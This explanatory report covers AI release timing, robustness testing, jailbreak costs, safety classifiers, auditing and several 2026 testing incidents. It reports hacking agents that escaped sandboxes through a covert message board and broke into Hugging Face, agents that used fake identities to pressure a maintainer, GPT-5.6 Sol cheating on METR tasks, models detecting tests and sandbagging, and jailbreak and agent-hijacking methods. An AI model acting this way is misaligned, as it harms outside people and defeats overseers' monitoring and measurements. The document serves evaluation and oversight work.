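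An industry should adopt the technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, including the loss from being unable to switch back. Industries with the least potential damage should therefore adopt first. In one example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, half of the industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back, and the yearly damage is one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

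Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should sometimes spread more slowly. Its potential damage grows along with its abilities, and more of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth favours faster adoption. They also find that companies adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. They consider letting low-risk industries choose freely while barring high-risk ones until a set date as one remedy.

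The most doubtful assumption is that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. In the example with 2.6% growth, the adoption rule keeps every industry on the old technology for about 18 years. In that time the estimated chance of a disaster falls from 20% to about 9%, even though nobody is using the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is reasonable for hacking abilities, which testers can measure before release, but less so for effects on schools or elections.

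In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that learning about AI's harms depends on using it. His model has two periods, and the chance of noticing a harm in the first equals the level of adoption, so nobody learns about harms in that period if nobody adopts AI.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this changes. Suppose full use brings $100 million of benefits in each of two periods, but there is a 35% chance that the technology is harmful, in which case full use also causes $300 million of damage per period. On average, full use in the first period loses $5 million. The table gives the expected total over both periods, assuming people make the best choice still open to them in the second.

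| First period | If people can stop using it | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| No use and no test | $0 | $0 |
| Full use | $60 million | −$10 million |
| Half use | $27.5 million | $10 million |
| No use, but a laboratory test that detects harm half the time | $30 million | $30 million |

If people can stop, full use is best. It has a small expected loss at the start, but people learn from it whether to continue, and that knowledge is worth $65 million in the second period. If they can't stop, the laboratory test is best, and partial use is better than full use. A better test would strengthen the case for waiting in both columns, and one that always detected harm would be worth $65 million.

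In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends running small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, instead of pausing. A staged release can serve as such an experiment if the early users resemble the later ones.

Gans's case for early adoption is weaker if use doesn't reveal harm quickly. In his model, full use in the first period always exposes a harmful technology, but developers can miss harm for months. Anthropic, for example, didn't find a January break-in until August. The model also assumes that society survives the first period and can act on what it learned, an assumption that fits job losses and misinformation better than human extinction.

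### Growth against the risk of extinction

In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI raises people's consumption by 10% for each year of use, but each year also carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. In this model, society should therefore use AI as long as the growth rate is more than about six times the yearly risk.

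With a 1% risk the ratio is 10, so it is worth starting. As people get richer, they value another year of life more highly relative to what they consume, and they should stop when they value it at 10 times their consumption. With a 2% risk the ratio is only 5, so they should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

The stopping point depends heavily on how much people gain from becoming richer. If every doubling of consumption improves their lives by the same amount, society should use AI for 40 years. This would carry a one-in-three chance of extinction and make people 55 times richer if they survived. If the benefit of extra consumption falls off faster, which is another common assumption, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

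A second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction. Under the more cautious assumption, Jones finds that 10% growth justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. Delaying AI could therefore do great harm if it would soon save many lives, though few individual releases come close to doubling life expectancy.

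Jones can't say how long a delay should last because he treats the risk as fixed, which makes k zero in the delay formula. He acknowledges that it may be best to wait until safety work has lowered the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones lets society pay to reduce the risk and finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers. This holds even if people place no value on future generations, but it depends on how well the spending works, which is uncertain in the same way as k.

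### Releases that nobody can undo

Waiting before an irreversible step preserves the chance to decide against it, which economists call option value. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) applies a standard rule for a company that must pay a cost I to launch a product whose future value is uncertain. The company should launch only when the product is worth at least I·β/(β − 1), where β is a number above 1 that depends partly on interest rates and uncertainty. If β is 2, a product that costs $100 million to launch should be worth at least $200 million before the company launches it. Greater uncertainty lowers β, which raises the value the product must reach.

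The effects of inaction can also be irreversible. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of climate policy, where governments could wait for better information, but the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime stays in the air for centuries. Waiting makes more sense the faster they can learn, and less sense the faster damage is approaching. Delaying a medical model raises a similar problem, because a later release can't help patients who have already died.

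Developers can't take back open-weight models once they release them, so H has to include harm from misuses nobody has thought of yet. Users can also train the model further to remove its refusals, so months spent improving those refusals may achieve little. The main benefit of waiting may be discovering that the model is too dangerous to release at all, a possibility the delay formula leaves out.

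OpenAI twice delayed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, which it had announced in March 2025. It first postponed the release in June, after what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called an "unexpected and quite amazing" research result, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025). On July 11, a week before the planned launch, Altman delayed it again, writing that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas" because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025).

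The models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, came out 25 days later. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes how OpenAI tried to imitate an attacker by training versions of the larger model on biology and hacking data and removing their tendency to refuse. OpenAI then measured how dangerous they had become. Neither version reached the "High" level of danger in the company's Preparedness Framework. The announcement does not date these tests, so some of them may have come before the delay.

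Outside reviewers improved OpenAI's work. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. One led OpenAI to correct a test of laboratory knowledge that had overestimated the models' performance. But OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, which excluded slower experiments, however informative.

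A longer delay might not have prevented much more harm. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), existing open models came close to matching even the maliciously trained version on most of the biology tests. This is like the earlier example of a rival's release, except that the rivals' models were already available. The delay wasn't necessarily a waste, since OpenAI needed test results to make the comparison.

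A test is worth waiting for only if some result would stop the release. When METR asked OpenAI what would count as "High", OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance. It did not share them, so METR could not check what result would have made OpenAI keep the weights private.

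## Robustness testing and what a pass shows

Before testing starts, someone has to decide which failure matters and how often it can be allowed to happen. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to let customers ask an AI model about their medicines. It most fears that the model will recommend a dangerous dose, and it might decide not to launch if this happens more than once in 100,000 questions. A company that skips this decision can still run thousands of tests, but it will be tempted to choose a limit afterwards that the results already meet.

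### From choosing inputs to retesting

The testers then need ordinary, unusual and hostile questions to put to the model. Ordinary questions can come from the pharmacy's own phone line. Unusual ones cover rare situations, such as a dose in the wrong unit or a patient with failing kidneys. Hostile ones come from people who want the model to fail, for instance by getting it to help with a poisoning. For a frontier model, the hostile inputs are mostly known jailbreaks and new ones that a red team invents.

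Robustness testing is more useful when testers ask ordinary questions before hostile ones. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, first gives a system a safety grade on a standard test, then attacks it with publicly known jailbreaks and reports the difference between the two results as the "resilience gap". Without the first grade, testers couldn't tell whether a model gives harmful answers only under attack or to anyone who asks.

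Testers should run the system in the form people will use, including its filters, and repeat each question because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The right setup also depends on the attacker, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filters off. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes testing closed models for its Safety Index through their developers' own services and running open-weight models without separate filters.

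People can't read and judge hundreds of thousands of answers, so testers often use another AI model to grade them and then check a sample by hand. A grader can mistake a vague answer for a dangerous one, or miss an error that a pharmacist would spot. Even a correct grade may be weak evidence of harm, because a model can agree to help with a weapon and then give useless instructions.

According to Fortune (2026), METR could not confidently measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model tried to cheat so often on METR's software tasks.

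When testers find a failure, the developer can retrain the model, add a filter or remove the feature. The testers then repeat the inputs that failed and try new variations on them, since the fix may cover only the exact wording in the report. They should also repeat inputs that caused failures in earlier versions. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attacks on the new model succeeded 98–100% of the time in every area they tested. Rerunning the old jailbreak before release would have exposed the problem.

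### What 10,000 clean trials prove

Suppose the pharmacy runs 10,000 tests and finds no dangerous doses. The true failure rate could be zero, or it could be low enough that no failure came up in the tests.

If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

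p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of a run with no failures would be less than one in 20.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

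So 10,000 clean trials can't rule out 30,000 dangerous answers in 100 million uses, though the real number may be far lower. To show that it meets its own limit of one in 100,000, the pharmacy would need about 300,000 clean trials. A single failure among them would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the pharmacy would need more trials.

The formula also depends on conditions that real tests often don't meet. The trials have to be independent, so 100 questions reworded 100 times each provide much less evidence than 10,000 separate questions. The test questions have to resemble the ones customers will ask. The grader has to notice every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound rises to 3/(0.8n), or about 0.04% for 10,000 trials.

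### Attackers who adapt

The formula is badly wrong when someone is trying to cause a failure. Suppose that one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. A test of 10,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of missing them all, and most customers will never type one. But an attacker can keep searching, learn from each refusal and reuse a prompt that works. If the attacker posts it online, the failure rate for everyone who copies it may be close to 100%.

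No number of random trials can establish an upper limit on how often deliberate attacks on a model will succeed. Evaluators therefore increasingly report how much time or money it takes to break the model's safeguards.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Using requests for help with biological weapons, it compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The older one took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack worked. The newer one required a new attack and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer, but its experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

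Those seven hours apply only to the best-defended subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, gives an example in which the same model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break, and open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

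More capable models aren't necessarily harder to attack successfully. In data from a public attack competition, general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' robustness. UK AISI attributes most of the variation to how much work companies do on their defences.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". A 10-minute result may only mean that the red team already knew a trick that worked. The team also gets better with practice, so a model that took seven hours last year might take less today even if it hasn't changed. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that the team more recently got hacking advice out of the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours.

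### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, expressed this kind of effort in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and wrote software that combined them. In July 2026 they tried the same combinations on four models, using requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

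| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 combinations guided by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated to be above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated to be above about $14,000 |

For hacking alone, the average cost for Grok 4.5 was only $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). With expert guidance, 77% of combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 6% of random combinations. Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 only in biological misuse, where experts found no universal jailbreaks, compared with ten in the older model.

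Under the 3/n rule, if 1,000 random combinations all fail to break a model, up to 0.3% of the possible combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 of them might work on Fable 5 or Sol. The $14,000 figure is also a statistical bound. An attacker would probably have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak this way, if one exists.

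An attacker may spend less than $14,000 by using methods that Timm and colleagues left out, which adjust an attack in response to the model's answers and are often more powerful. The British red team does adapt its attacks, and six hours of a specialist's time normally costs much less than $14,000. The figure also doesn't apply to someone who reuses another person's jailbreak, which may be free.

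Even so, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four models and found very large differences between them. An attacker who can't break Fable 5 can try Grok instead. FAR.AI argues that developers could close the gap with defences their competitors already use, such as separate filters for requests and answers.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, has results for some of the models released since July. It reports the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with a dangerous request. In mid-November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons requests was 5.7% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with ten tries would succeed 44% of the time with Gemini and 13% with Astra. With 50 tries, the chances would be 95% and 51%. Real attempts aren't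 independent, but a low success rate per attempt can still give a persistent attacker a high chance of succeeding. Getting one harmful answer is also easier than finding a universal jailbreak, so these figures aren't comparable with FAR.AI's.

### The recall of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 was recalled three days after its release. Anthropic launched it on June 9, 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, while Fable 5 was for everyone else.

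Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving people from other teams. It trained the model to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic also warned at launch that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

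On June 12, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

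Nobody seems to dispute that the method worked, but there was disagreement over how much it mattered. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* notes that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block this type of use, and that the government acted out of concern for national security. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow". It gave the same task to weaker models, and many of them, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also found the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

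If Anthropic's tests are right, the safeguard failed but the failure added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. The recall would then have prevented very little harm, and it left every user without access to the model for 19 days. But Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion. Its comparison also covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so it can't rule out that the same method would have worked on harder ones.

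The government and the company had no agreed way to settle the matter. Soon after the model's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating hacking jailbreaks from CJS-0 (information only) to CJS-4 (critical). The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily people can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. Each level is several times as serious as the one below.

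A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a user jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a security flaw from 2021. This would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. By this logic the Amazon jailbreak would probably score zero too, which would benefit the company that drafted the scale. Assessors can raise a score if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

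In November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a shared rating system with similar criteria (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A common scale would help only if developers don't grade their own failures. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that researchers who find jailbreaks still lack a safe and reliable way to report them.

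While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the method in Amazon's report, and says it blocks that method more than 99% of the time. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the government allowed it back for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, before lifting the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned for everyone on July 1.

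The 99% figure comes from retesting an old failure. It is useful, but it doesn't show how the classifier handles methods that Amazon didn't try. FAR.AI's tests are somewhat better evidence of that, because they took place two weeks after the model's return and used a wide range of attacks.

### False positives and the safety margin

The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, partly by design. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, because a dangerous request can look almost the same. It calls this buffer a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

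A wider margin can also limit the harm from a jailbreak. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the harmless requests in the margin, such as a search for flaws that other tools can find anyway. Anthropic believes this happened with Amazon's method.

Dangerous requests are rare, so most of the requests that even a good filter blocks are harmless. In a hypothetical example, users make a million requests about computer security, and 1,000 are dangerous.

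| Safety margin | Dangerous requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Wide | 990 | 10 | 100,000 |

The wide margin blocks 90 more dangerous requests and 90,000 more harmless ones, or 1,000 harmless requests for every extra dangerous one. That is a very bad trade-off if the danger is a defaced website, but possibly a good one if it is an attack on a power grid. A better classifier can block more dangerous requests and fewer harmless ones, but it takes time to build.

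Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 before it had a more precise classifier for biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and had a less capable Claude model answer them instead. Anthropic knew this would annoy many people with harmless questions, but it estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

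A broad filter in effect stages the release by subject. A programmer got the full model in June, while someone who wanted help with a blood test had to wait. The filter lowers c, the monthly loss from waiting in the delay formula, because only people with certain questions have to wait.

Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with help from outside experts and retrained the classifier. On August 7, it released an update that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Users can now get answers about lab results, symptoms and biology lessons from the full model, and doctors can get more help with clinical work.

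The 85% figure counts blocks, so a developer could produce the same drop by letting dangerous questions through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful questions and research that someone could misuse, but it gives no figure for those the classifier misses. Fable 5 also still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so in August Anthropic said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Those are among the uses where a stronger model might do the most good.

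Measuring only refusals of harmful requests would hide all of this, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis therefore also counts how often a model answers harmless requests on the same subjects. Its index gives more weight to refusals because it covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons and harm to children. It leaves out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgment, which are also the subjects where a false positive is hardest to define.

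### When a model suspects a test

A test result is useful only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and models increasingly detect when something looks like a test. Alignment evaluations give a model an opportunity to misbehave and check whether it does. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation, according to results in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

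The model may behave well whether or not it suspects a test, but its suspicion leaves testers with very little to compare. If they ran 1,000 such cases and saw no misbehaviour, only about 40 would show what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test, and 40 clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of about 7%.

A model that detects that it is being tested can also hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Like GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's tests, some models that UK AISI studied could sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool an automated monitor. As of late 2025, the institute had not detected any model sandbagging unprompted.

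Models can also mistake the real world for a test, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it attacked a real company. Training a model to ignore signs of a test could therefore be dangerous, because a model that can't tell a simulation from reality may do real damage while acting as if it were in a test. Making tests more realistic avoids this problem but has its own risks.

### Tests that caused harm

To find out the most a model can do, testers often remove its filters, give it a very difficult hacking task and let it work alone for hours. In 2026 these tests repeatedly led to attacks on real companies and people.

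OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the most serious case to ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran these tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service for downloading software packages.

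OpenAI's agents had been misusing that service since May. During training runs, they worked out how to leave each other messages on it and reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym tests, but the people on call decided they didn't need to stop the tests. The service crashed on July 4. OpenAI cleaned it up and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, although its incident leaders had not grasped how much the agents were communicating.

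By the next day, the agents had rebuilt their message board and were online again. They found login credentials for Hugging Face that other people had accidentally exposed, and used them along with previously unknown flaws to get into the company's systems between July 11 and July 13. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running a research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the work, though GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

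The agents were looking for answers to the test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read about ExploitGym online and thought that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

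OpenAI ran these tests without some protections that it already used elsewhere. It later found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI also wasn't running its system for monitoring models' reasoning on these tests. It estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

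Removing a model's filters gives a better measure of what it can do, and therefore of what would happen if someone stole it or got around its safeguards. Testers can still monitor the model while its filters are off. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all tests and trial-and-error training in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. When one of the most severe alerts goes off, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

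The British institute had an incident of its own less than two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, so the incident did not involve an escape.

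In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but concluded that several came close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

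Some of the tasks were impossible here too, or at least looked that way. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the exercise. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The institute also had no live monitoring designed for the tests. Its general security system detected unusual data leaving the network on July 28, three days after the behaviour started, and staff shut everything down within an hour of the alert.

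Accidents like these reduce testing. AISI paused its most dangerous hacking evaluations while it improved its security, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that pause. On October 1, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, which testers must now justify for each evaluation. These restrictions protect outsiders, but a sealed-off network gives a model one more reason to suspect that it's in a test.

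## External auditing and who checks the developer

Developers do most of the checking of their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 519 evaluations that companies cited in 75 system cards, the documents they publish about new models. The companies ran 68% of these evaluations internally. A company has a reason to judge its own models favorably, and even a careful one can miss something an outsider would notice.

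An outside test measures what a model does or how well its safeguards hold, while an audit also checks the company's claims and practices. A tester with access to GPT-5.6 Sol can find out how well it writes code, but not whether OpenAI monitors everything its own staff do with it, which is the kind of question an audit should answer.

Most outside work so far has been testing. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs that developers give outsiders: confirming internal results, trying different methods, and supplying expertise the company lacks. Confirming results is the closest of these to an audit, though it usually checks the company's tests more than the company itself. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues for going further in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests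 of a finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### How an audit works

An auditor and the company being audited first have to agree on what to examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, because an audit can be right about the part it covers and still miss the main danger. Suppose a developer claims that nobody on its staff can use a new model until the security team has approved the controls around it. The auditor might find the approval for the best-known model in order and never hear of an experimental version that engineers have used for weeks. A company can also change a filter the day after the auditor tests it, or guard its public product well while leaving the model's trained parameters open to theft. A thief could then run the model without the filters.

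The auditor then needs a standard, because without one "approved" could mean a signed checklist or a nod in a meeting. A standard can come from the law, industry practice or the company's own policies. Company policies are convenient, but a company can write rules that it already meets. An auditor also can't check whether a company stayed below a limit if its policies don't set one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers' safety practices, reports that their published frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority.

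What an auditor can find out depends on access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal calculations, and white-box access covers its trained parameters, training data and development records. To check the approval claim, an auditor needs usage logs, meeting notes and interviews with engineers more than access to the model.

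The auditor could pick 40 models and compare each one's approval date with its first recorded use. The auditor should choose the sample, since the company would be tempted to offer its tidiest cases. If the audit also tests a model, the setup needs care. OpenAI warns that the harness around a model can change how well it uses tools or recovers from mistakes. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments where the company can't watch or influence the tests, so that it can't prepare the model for particular questions.

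If 38 of the 40 models had their approval in time, the auditor must judge whether the other two were clerical slips or a sign that engineers ignore the rule when in a hurry. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor, like a financial auditor, count it against the company if it withheld some of the logs without a good reason.

The company can correct factual errors in the audit report and remove secrets before publication, but it shouldn't be able to change the auditor's conclusion. The board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Someone has to check that the company fixed what the auditor found. Because findings go out of date, Brundage and colleagues propose a deep review of slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, an extra review after a release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of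 settings that can change daily.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits with the same clean result can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four "AI Assurance Levels".

| Level | Time | Access | What auditors can detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some documents and interviews | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps in one system | $300,000–$600,000 |
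| 2: moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; incident records; staff from several departments | Sloppy practice, broken rules and cherry-picked results in the areas examined | About $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; the right to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
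| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This conclusion covers only one system and reveals very little about the company. At the second level, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, check that the model they examined is the one the public gets, and look for sandbagging. They can catch carelessness, but a company that set out to deceive them would probably succeed.

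The fourth level borrows from arms control, where each side assumes the other may cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety. The fourth level isn't feasible yet, and the third is at best very difficult. In January 2026 they recommended the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected the second to become practical by mid-2026. They attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates, so the table is better for comparing the levels than for budgeting.

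### What outsiders have found so far

In June, METR (2026) reported on its attempt to test GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire. METR normally measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. In one, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it slipped exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

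METR's estimate depended almost entirely on what it did with the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR trusts |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the general trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI, Sol's developer, had supplied.

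METR also found the open cheating somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents of misbehaviour and OpenAI had shared them, so worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. But a cleaner record for the next model could be a bad sign, because the model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR could not settle this with a pre-release test, which doesn't include deep access to the company's internal systems.

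METR has come closer to auditing when it has examined a company's arguments. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. An ordinary test would have confirmed that the model was not very dangerous but would not have exposed the weak reasoning. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model.

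Government testers have found flaws that a developer could fix quickly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security vulnerabilities. An attacker could combine them with a method of hijacking the AI agent to get into the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to unreleased safeguards and a version of the model without refusals, sent more than a dozen reports about ways to get help with biological weapons. Both institutes had unusually detailed access to the product and its defences, but neither was examining how OpenAI used its models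 internally.

None of these cases shows how often testers miss something, because nobody knows what there was to find. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by planting a flaw. They trained a model to pursue the secret goal of exploiting known errors in the automated grader that scores a model's answers during training. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its parameters and training data found the goal. The fourth team could only put questions to the model and didn't find it.

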